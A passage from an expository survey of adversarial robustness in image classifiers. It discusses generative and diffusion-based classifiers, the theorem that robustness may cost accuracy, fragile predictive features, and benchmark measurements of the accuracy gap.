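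Suppose an image has a likelihood of 0.0004 under "cat" and 0.0001 under "dog". If cats and dogs are equally common, the probability of "cat" is 0.0004 / 0.0005, or 80%. If nine out of ten pictures show dogs and the rest show cats, multiplying each likelihood by its category's frequency gives 0.00004 for "cat" and 0.00009 for "dog", and the probability of "cat" drops to 31%.

An image of random static might have likelihoods a million times smaller but in the same ratio. With equal priors, Bayes' rule would still give "cat" 80%. But such small likelihoods show that neither category fits, and a classifier can use this by adding a small constant to both likelihoods. With a constant of 0.00001, the static gets 50% for each category, while the first image still gets 79% for "cat".

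### One model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built a classifier of this kind, including the added constant, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They called the method analysis by synthesis, or ABS. MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

For each digit they trained a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder G turns z back into an image. The encoder is itself a neural network that an attacker could fool, so ABS does not use it after training. It classifies an image by searching:

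1. For each of the ten digits, it tries 8,000 random values of z and keeps the best.
2. It improves that value with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It scores the digit by how closely the decoder's image matches the real one, with a penalty D(z) for unusual values of z.
4. It converts the ten scores into probabilities and picks the highest.

In symbols, the score for digit c is

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \Big[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; D(z) \Big]$$

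where σ sets how much a mismatch counts.

This form allows a guarantee. Leave out the penalty D for simplicity, and suppose the image shows a 7. Let d₇ be its distance from the nearest image that the "7" decoder can make, and d₁ its distance from the nearest image that the "1" decoder can make. An attacker who moves the image by an ℓ2 distance ε can increase d₇ by at most ε and reduce d₁ by at most ε. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

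$$\varepsilon < \frac{d_1 - d_7}{2}$$

With distances of 4 and 5.4, no change smaller than 0.7 can turn the 7 into a 1, because neither distance can change by more than the image does. An ordinary network's internal representation can change by more. The full calculation gives an average guarantee of 0.69 on MNIST, compared with 0.48 in earlier work by Hein and Andriushchenko. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best z, and Schott and colleagues think the search comes very close.

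They then attacked ABS under three norms. The third, ℓ0, counts how many pixels the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, some versions of the classifiers rounded every pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

| Network | Clean | ℓ2, budget 1.5 | ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
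| Ordinary | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS lost almost no clean accuracy and did well under two norms without training on any attack, whereas adversarial training mainly helped under the norm it had used. The poor ℓ∞ result is unsurprising, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, and the median successful attack on ABS needed only 2.3. Rounding the pixels raises ABS's ℓ∞ accuracy to 77%, but it also raises an ordinary network's from 0% to 64%, so the generative model accounts for little of the 77%.

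The smallest changes that made ABS misclassify an image often produced something between two digits, which a person might also misread. The changes that caused errors in the ordinary network were almost imperceptible.

ABS has no directly usable gradient, so Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically, used several gradient-free attacks and designed one attack specifically for ABS. This attack finds the best image that another digit's decoder can make and repeatedly moves the input 1% of the way towards it. It left accuracy at 85% under ℓ2, higher than some general attacks did, so a better-designed attack might reduce accuracy further.

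Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Denoised Internal Models*, retested ABS with 42 attacks from a standard library and got similar figures: 83% under ℓ2, 3% under ℓ∞ and 76% under ℓ0. They also proposed a variant loosely based on the brain. It first removes noise, as they suggest the thalamus does, and then passes the image to ten autoencoders, each trained to reproduce one digit and return a blank image for the others. When both models used rounded pixels, the variant kept at least 45% accuracy under every norm, compared with 41% for ABS, but its accuracy on clean images was only 96%. The retest is a useful replication, but the library attacks it used were not adaptive.

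### From digits to photographs

ABS worked poorly on photographs, classifying only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary experiment. Its search also becomes slower with each added category.

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) reduced the computation this method needs. Their deep Bayes classifiers share one model among all categories, and an encoder replaces the long search by proposing ten likely values of z for each category. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still below 50%, so they tested on two of its categories, aeroplanes and frogs. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, four generative designs kept between 67% and 84% accuracy on images that every tested network had classified correctly before the attack. This is a large budget, but aeroplanes and frogs are easy to tell apart. On MNIST, with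 all ten digits and a budget of 0.3, the same four designs kept between 2% and 30% accuracy, far below what adversarial training achieves.

To handle all ten CIFAR-10 categories, Li and colleagues gave the generative classifier features from an ordinary network, VGG16, instead of pixels. Clean accuracy rose to about 90%, and the combination was more robust than VGG16 alone. But the likelihood now describes VGG16's features, and a small change to an image can alter those features greatly, so the argument behind ABS's guarantee no longer applies. Li and colleagues also found that gradient-free attacks were less effective than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated a deep Bayes classifier along with twelve other defences.

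A later method replaces the autoencoder with a conditional generator, a network that makes an image from a label and a random vector z. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, search for the z that best reproduces the input under each label, then choose the label that gives the closest match. They run 200 search steps from each of ten starting points for every label, or 20,000 steps per image when there are ten labels.

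On MNIST, the method had 97.5% clean accuracy and 85.8% accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.3, where adversarial training had 92.0%. It lost much of its white-box robustness on Fashion-MNIST, a moderately harder set of small grey pictures of clothes without scenery. Clean accuracy there was 84.5%, and accuracy under PGD was 36.9%, compared with 71.7% for adversarial training. The method beat adversarial training by about three to four points against black-box attacks on Fashion-MNIST.

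Backgrounds can mislead a classifier that compares likelihoods, because the likelihood of an image depends on every pixel, and most pixels in a photograph may belong to the background. Suppose a picture shows a frog on grass. The "frog" model gives the frog's pixels a log-likelihood 50 units higher than the "deer" model does. But the "deer" model was trained on more grass and gives the background a log-likelihood 60 units higher. The total favours "deer" by 10 units, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. Digits on a blank background avoid this problem. Li and colleagues suspected that their pixel-by-pixel comparison of images was poorly suited to photographs, partly because their likelihoods failed to flag some visibly distorted pictures as unusual.

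### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, describe photographs much better than autoencoders do. In training, one adds random noise to an image, and the model learns to estimate that noise, given the image's category. To classify a new picture, one adds noise to it, runs the model once for each category and picks the category that gives the smallest error:

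$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{n,t}\Big[ w_t \,\big\| \hat{n}_\theta(x_t, t, y) - n \big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

Here n is the noise, x_t is the picture with noise at level t, n̂ is the model's estimate of the noise, and w_t is a weight. The average error approximates the negative log-likelihood, so this is Bayes' rule with equally common categories.

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) added a cleaning step before such a classifier. It makes five small changes to the picture, altering each value by at most 8/255 in total, to make it more probable as an image, regardless of category. They called the whole system the Robust Diffusion Classifier and compared it with two earlier generative classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images. One is a score-based classifier by Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), which computes the likelihood from a diffusion model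 in another way. The other is the Joint Energy Model by Grathwohl and colleagues (2019), which learns the probability of images and categories together. The last column shows results for an attack that shifts pixels slightly without changing their brightness.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
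| Score-based classifier | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Joint Energy Model | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| Diffusion classifier, no cleaning | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Cleaning, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

On these figures, the full system beat adversarial training under all three attacks, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Its lead under ℓ∞ is less than five points, and with 512 images each score has a margin of error of nearly four points. Its lead on shifted pixels is much larger, but that attack did not change any correct answers from the diffusion classifier without cleaning, so it may not have worked on this kind of system.

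The score-based classifier's results matter more for the theory. It applies Bayes' rule to a good model of photographs and reaches 95% clean accuracy, but it has no robustness. Choosing the category with the highest likelihood is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. The cleaning step also seems to account for much of the robustness under ℓ∞, since it brought even an ordinary classifier to 71.7%.

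Chen and colleagues also derive, in theory, the diffusion classifier with the lowest possible error on the training and test images together, and find that it has 100% robust accuracy. This classifier has in effect stored every test image with its label, and it classifies an attacked image by comparing it with the stored originals. Almost any method that could look up the original would do as well, so the result is weak evidence of robustness on new images.

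#### Cost and randomness make the attacks hard to judge

The attacker needs the gradient through the cleaning process. Computing it exactly for five cleaning steps took too much memory, so Chen and colleagues used an approximation that treats cleaning as if it left the image unchanged. With a single step they could compare the two, and robust accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.5% with the exact gradient and 69.9% with the approximation. This is reassuring, but the results might still differ with five steps. Another of their adaptive attacks left accuracy at 90.0%, no lower than on clean images, so it was not a useful test of the defence.

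Some of the measured robustness could also come from randomness, because the cleaning step normally picks one noise level at random each time. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all noise levels instead, the accuracy of cleaning followed by an ordinary classifier fell from 71.7% to 2.3% under ℓ∞ attacks. The same change lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy only from 80.1% to 73.2%, in a slower version of the system. So random choices may explain most of the benefit of cleaning on its own, but apparently not most of the full system's robustness.

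The defence's designers ran all these tests, and related defences have proved less robust when tested more closely. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean images for an ordinary classifier. Its reported robust accuracy was 71.3%, but Chen and colleagues themselves reduced this to 44.5% by attacking it with exact gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes further evidence that earlier studies overestimated the gains from diffusion models, and notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests.

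These classifiers are slow, which limits both testing and use. The Robust Diffusion Classifier took 1.43 seconds per image on one graphics card, about 140 times as long as an adversarially trained network, even with a modified model that handles all ten categories at once. Without that modification it took 9.86 seconds, and the classification part of that time grows in proportion to the number of categories, so it would be very slow on ImageNet, which has 1,000. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes a design that needs less computation and reports competitive robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

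More recent work keeps the diffusion model but drops Bayes' rule. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on features from inside a diffusion model and reports good robustness without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the robust accuracy of one diffusion-based method drops substantially when the attack averages over the method's randomness. It therefore uses diffusion models only during adversarial training, to supply extra images and to guide the network's features, and finds that both improve robustness. The finished classifier is an ordinary network that AutoAttack can test. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or a search for each image, because adaptive attacks often break them. The Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.7% therefore should not be compared with the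 leaderboard's top score of 73.71%.

### Do generative classifiers make human errors?

If people do recognise things by inferring causes, generative classifiers should resemble them in other ways. Jaini and colleagues tested three image generators as classifiers on 17 sets of unusual but non-adversarial pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs, and compared the generators with 90 people.

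Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When people identified a picture as one of the two objects, they went by shape 96% of the time. The generators Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti did so 99%, 93% and 92% of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did so only 21% of the time.

Jaini and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is whether a classifier fails on the same pictures as people do. If o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, then

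$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so e is 68%. If they match on 84%, κ is 0.5. Imagen scored 0.31, the highest of any model at the time, while two people compared with each other average 0.43. But Stable Diffusion (0.26) and Parti (0.23) did no better than the best ordinary networks, so only one of the three generators supports the result for errors.

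A simpler explanation for Imagen's score is that it shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) shrank the pictures in the same way for a version of CLIP, which is not a generative classifier. CLIP's error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35 and its shape bias from 60% to 91%. Blurring the pictures instead raised them to 0.37 and 96%. Wolff and colleagues point out that the people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and that human vision picks up mostly coarse detail in so short a time.

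Shrinking the images accounts well for Imagen's likeness to people, but it cannot explain why the other two generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, prefer shape. They worked at 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels, and the original pictures were only 224 pixels wide. Noise in diffusion training may be part of the reason. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 with similar noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, although its errors became slightly less like people's.

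A more demanding comparison uses pictures designed to separate the models. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and adjusted it until two classifiers confidently gave different answers. People then judged the result. Since the classifiers disagree, at least one of them must also disagree with people, and nobody has to decide in advance what the picture really shows. (A 2026 study has since applied the method to ImageNet.)

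ABS predicted people's judgements best on MNIST, and the Joint Energy Model did so on CIFAR-10, though neither fully explained them. Both models learn how images are distributed, and both predicted the judgements better than networks that learn only to assign labels. These results support the theory better than the shape results do, because blur is not an obvious explanation here. They are less encouraging about robustness, because the Joint Energy Model is the same kind of classifier that kept only 8.2% accuracy at the usual budget in Chen and colleagues' tests.

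## The view that robustness costs accuracy

Most of the defences described so far lost clean accuracy as they gained robustness. Many researchers think some loss is unavoidable, because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one rely on different information in the image. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on improving adversarial training, calls the trade-off inherent, though it also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on this.

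*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. It defines a simple task and proves that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on it.

### A task with an unavoidable cost

Each input in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

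The feature x₁ is reliable but not perfect. The other d features are weak. Each is mostly random noise, shifted slightly (by η) towards the correct label.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A weak feature on its own gives the right label only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is correct about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the reliable feature.

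An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. This moves the typical average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the first classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The second classifier keeps its 95% accuracy because the reliable feature is always +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. The classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy, 99.95%, combines both kinds of feature, but its accuracy falls to about 0.6% under this attack.

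The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves.

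The proof depends on two situations that look identical to the classifier. Take an input with the label +1 whose reliable feature is correct. After the attack, its reliable feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. The same combination occurs in clean inputs with the label −1 whenever the reliable feature happens to be wrong. Since the classifier cannot tell these cases apart, the share it gets right in one is the share it gets wrong in the other. The clean cases make up 5% of all clean inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked cases right, and since these are 95% of all attacked inputs, that comes to 19%. (The other 5% of attacked inputs cannot raise the limit.)

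### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on assumptions about the task. It holds for any classifier, even one with full knowledge of that task, so more training data or a larger network would not help.

One is that the reliable feature sometimes fails. If p were 1, it would give perfect accuracy with or without an attacker. If p were 0.999, using it alone would lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how much the robust features miss, and nobody knows the equivalent of p for photographs.

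The budget also has to be large enough to reverse the weak features. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.06, their average would still be right about 97.7% of the time under attack. It would then beat the reliable feature on both clean and robust accuracy, so there would be no reason to give up the weak features.

For the trade-off to matter, the weak features together must also be more accurate than the reliable one. Here they are, because their noise is independent. If all 10,000 shared the same noise, averaging them would still give the right label only 51% of the time. The pixels of a photograph fall between these two cases, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The proof also assumes that the reliable feature's mistakes are unrelated to the weak features, but in a photograph, poor light might degrade both.

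Finally, the inputs for the two labels overlap, so the same input could have either label. People who argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy begin by denying that photographs of different objects overlap in this way.

### The same pattern in real images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the pattern in real images by training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label gave a robust classifier. Adding less correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust, as the theory predicts.

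They also trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ∞ budgets, and attacked each one with the budget it had trained on:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Adding clean images to the training did not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. At 8/255, an even mix of clean and attacked images raised clean accuracy by about five points and lowered robust accuracy by about four.

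However, adversarial training with very small budgets slightly raised clean accuracy on MNIST, from 99.31% to 99.41% in one case. Adversarial training also helped when there were few training images, probably because the attacked images served as extra examples. This benefit shrank as the training set grew, and with the full CIFAR-10 set, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

More recent results also suggest that clean accuracy and robustness do not trade off one for one. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a method that trains on several perturbation budgets at once. Giving clean images more weight raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8% and its accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5% to 44.9%. In a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points.

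### Predictive features that people cannot see

The toy task would matter little if photographs contained nothing like its weak features. Several of the same researchers set out to show that they do. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

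$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the toy task, the reliable feature scores 0.90 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second, so it is both useful and robust. Each weak feature scores 0.03 on the first measure and −0.03 on the second, so it is useful but not robust.

To find out whether fragile features help with real photographs, they ran the following experiment:

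1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and picked a category at random, such as "cat".
2. They changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

Most of the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The tiny changes must contain patterns that also distinguish cats from other things in unaltered photographs.

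In theory, the altered images might have contained a little of the cat's visible appearance. A stricter version of the experiment therefore gave every image in a category the same wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs, so that the network would learn to link anything visibly dog-like with the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

They also did the reverse, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network with good clean accuracy. This suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from the content of the images rather than from ordinary training itself.

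These experiments are good evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but they do not show that every attack exploits such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which fool a network without using any predictive pattern. Fixing these bugs should not reduce accuracy.

The existence of fragile features also doesn't prove that robustness reduces accuracy. If the robust features are enough to classify every image correctly, a classifier loses no accuracy by ignoring the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a task very similar to theirs where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, which adversarial training finds but ordinary training does not.

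#### How much the fragile features add

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment on five kinds of small medical image. A network trained only on fragile features scored 59% on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. They then compared ordinary and adversarial training, using the same architecture and tuning each network carefully. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by between 2 and 12 points. The largest loss was on the tissue slides, where accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%.

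The careful tuning makes this one of the fairer comparisons, although it covers only one architecture and images of 32 × 32 pixels. The fragile features generally hurt accuracy when the images were corrupted. On blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. The ordinary network did better on corrupted images in only one of the five tasks.

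Fragile features can also mislead a network on clean images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 76.2% for the ordinary version, 72.0% for one trained with a budget of 1/255, and 63.9% for one trained with 4/255. Of all the images, 8.6% were classified correctly by the ordinary version but not the 1/255 version, and 4.5% by the 1/255 version but not the ordinary one. The usual figure for lost accuracy is the difference between these two shares.

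Any two networks disagree about some images, so fragile features may not explain all of the 4.5%. But in a test with another robust version, removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer on about 32% of the images that only the robust network had got right. This fits the idea that fine detail had misled the ordinary network, though almost any alteration would change some borderline answers.

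### How large the cost is in practice

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* gives the broadest measurements. The table shows the results for its 186 robust networks, grouped by task. Differences are in percentage points of clean accuracy, and an exact match is an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one.

| Task | Robust networks | Average difference | Exact matches only | Best single result |
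|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 networks) | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 networks) | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 networks) | −6.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 networks) | +0.4 |

Counting only exact matches narrows the range of average losses to between 4.0 and 14.0 points. Bunzel counts two robust networks that beat their ordinary matches, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 exception relies on a stand-in architecture. Among exact matches for that task, every robust network did worse than the ordinary one.

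Bunzel uses stand-ins in 94 of the 184 matches, and they can distort the result in either direction. WideResNet-70-16, which many of the best robust networks use, has no published ordinary accuracy, so Bunzel compares it with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The smaller network is likely to be less accurate, which would make the accuracy lost to robustness look too small.

On CIFAR-100 the error probably goes the other way. The leading robust network there has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its ordinary match. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the figure Bunzel uses for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The typical ordinary network in the CIFAR-100 comparison scores only 80.75%. A CIFAR-10 score seems to have ended up in the CIFAR-100 comparison, which would inflate the 17.5-point average. The 14.0 points from exact matches is a better estimate, even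 though it comes from only ten networks.

Even in exact matches, the two networks may have been trained quite differently, because the ordinary accuracies come from papers and public collections of trained networks. The ImageNet references use an older training recipe, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data. Both differences would tend to make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. A better test would train both networks in each pair the same way.

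The loss of accuracy also seems to be shrinking. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best accuracy of ordinary networks rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to about 14, although the networks compared were not matched for architecture. Some loss may be unavoidable, but the early figures clearly overstated it.

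### Robustness during ordinary training

If networks gain accuracy by learning fragile features, robustness should fall as ordinary training goes on. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked robustness in 231 fine-tuned networks. The researchers adapted a network already trained on 14 million images to new sets of pictures, using seven fine-tuning methods that were not designed to make it robust. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly attacked the network with 15-step PGD at 1/255.

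On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. It also rose and then fell on the other datasets, to varying degrees. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy barely changed over the last two percentage points of improvement in clean accuracy. On harder tasks, such as telling 200 species of bird apart, robust accuracy fell sharply over the last ten percentage points of improvement.

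The early rise is expected, because a network that cannot yet classify clean images cannot classify adversarial ones either. Robust accuracy later fell even though clean accuracy was still improving. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first adapts the features it has already learned and then learns fragile features of the new images. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not measure which features the networks used.

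None of these networks had adversarial training, so the fall also shows that the conflict is not just a side effect of that training. But the attack budget was only a quarter of the usual one for large photographs, and even the peak of 25% is low, so the study gives little evidence about networks that are already robust. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as clip art instead of photographs, rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off, so it did not show the same conflict.

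### An experiment with inserted pixels

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, raised clean accuracy to see how robustness would change. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting constant-valued rows and columns of pixels between the original ones. A ResNet-18 trained on the enlarged images had 95.63% clean accuracy, compared with 90.47% on the originals.

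They report that this gain came with a loss of robustness, but their figures do not really support that. Averaged over five attacks at 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.06% for the ordinary network and 0.00% with inserted pixels, so the ordinary network had almost no robustness to lose. A fair test would use much smaller perturbations or start from a network that was already robust.

In a second test, Bai and colleagues attacked the enlarged images and then reset the inserted pixels to their original value before classifying the images. Average robust accuracy rose to 81.87%. They conclude that the network is vulnerable almost entirely through the inserted pixels and stable under changes to the real ones.

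That conclusion goes too far, because the attacks did not take the reset into account. They spent much of their effort on pixels that the defence then wiped clean. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the real pixels, and nobody has shown that the network would survive this. There is also a warning sign in the results: a simple 10-step attack reduced accuracy to 60.0%, while AutoAttack, which should be stronger, left it at 86.3%. (Bai and colleagues do say that they are not proposing a defence.)

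The spacing of the inserted pixels also made a large difference. With one spacing, accuracy after the reset was 0.00% under AutoAttack, although clean accuracy was still 95.1%. A network that was stable with respect to the real pixels should not be this easy to break.

Enlarging the images may have raised clean accuracy simply by preserving more detail. The first layer of this ResNet-18 moves across the image two pixels at a time, which discards detail from a 32 × 32 image. The experiment shows that clean accuracy rose by five points, but not that this rise made the network less robust.

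### Do these results apply to defences with a human model?

The theorem applies to any classifier on the toy task, including an exact copy of the human visual system, so no filter, brain recording or theory of perception could avoid the trade-off there. If photographs resemble the toy task closely enough, every defence that uses a model of the human observer must lose some accuracy on them too.

Such a defence can still influence which features the classifier relies on. In the toy task, an observer who could see only the reliable feature would score 95% and would never fall for the attack. By this reasoning, a perfect model of human vision would be as robust and as accurate as people are. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, and suggest that networks may do better by using fragile features that people ignore. Poor image quality could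 also explain part of the gap, since the CIFAR10H volunteers often disagreed about blurry pictures.

The measurements cover a much narrower range of defences than the theorem. VanillaBench covers mostly adversarial training, and RobustBench's rules against randomness and per-image searches exclude VOneNet, R-Blur, ABS and the Robust Diffusion Classifier. The average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a defence based on human vision would lose.

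The loss of clean accuracy can vary a lot between methods, even for the same starting network. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, tested versions of CLIP on 16 image datasets. Three kinds of adversarial fine-tuning lowered its average clean accuracy from 69.8% to between 49.6% and 56.3%. Their method, which kept clean accuracy at 67.0%, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, blurs the image slightly and mixes a fixed pattern into the output of an early layer. Its robust accuracy at 4/255, under one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD, was 57.2%, compared with 52.8% for the best of the three kinds of fine-tuning.

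The robustness figures need some caution, because ordinary PGD, which should be the weaker attack, reduced the new method to 53.5%, about the same as the best fine-tuned network. In a version that needed no training, the difference between the two attacks was larger, 39.2% against 48.4%. A weaker attack doing more damage than a stronger one is a common sign of gradient masking, and the published tests do not include an attack designed for the method. If the robustness is real, though, most of the clean accuracy that CLIP lost came from the fine-tuning method rather than from an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy.

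## The view that the cost can be avoided

Many researchers think a classifier can be robust without giving up accuracy. Their simplest argument is that people recognise objects accurately in ordinary photographs, and still do when an attacker alters the photographs slightly. If both claims are true, at least one system is both accurate and robust, and a network could in principle be too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that a brain known to resist such attacks would be an existence proof for a similar mechanism in machines.

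This conclusion applies only to accuracy up to the human level, and networks now beat people on some benchmarks. If that extra accuracy comes from fragile features, as Tsipras and colleagues suggest, making a network as robust as a person might still mean losing it.

The premise that people are robust is also much less certain than the premise that they are accurate. The usual evidence for it is that images which fool a network look unchanged to people. But for a person these are transferred attacks, because the attacker computed the change on a network, not a brain. Orhan and Lake's undefended ResNet-50 withstood most transferred images but no white-box attacks. People who have been tested only with transferred images might be just as fragile. Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, because that would take a complete model of their brain.

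### Attacks designed to transfer to people

Elsayed and colleagues made transfer to people as likely as they could. They computed each change on ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer that blurred the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. Their ℓ∞ limit was 32/255, eight times the usual one for ImageNet. Each of 38 people saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

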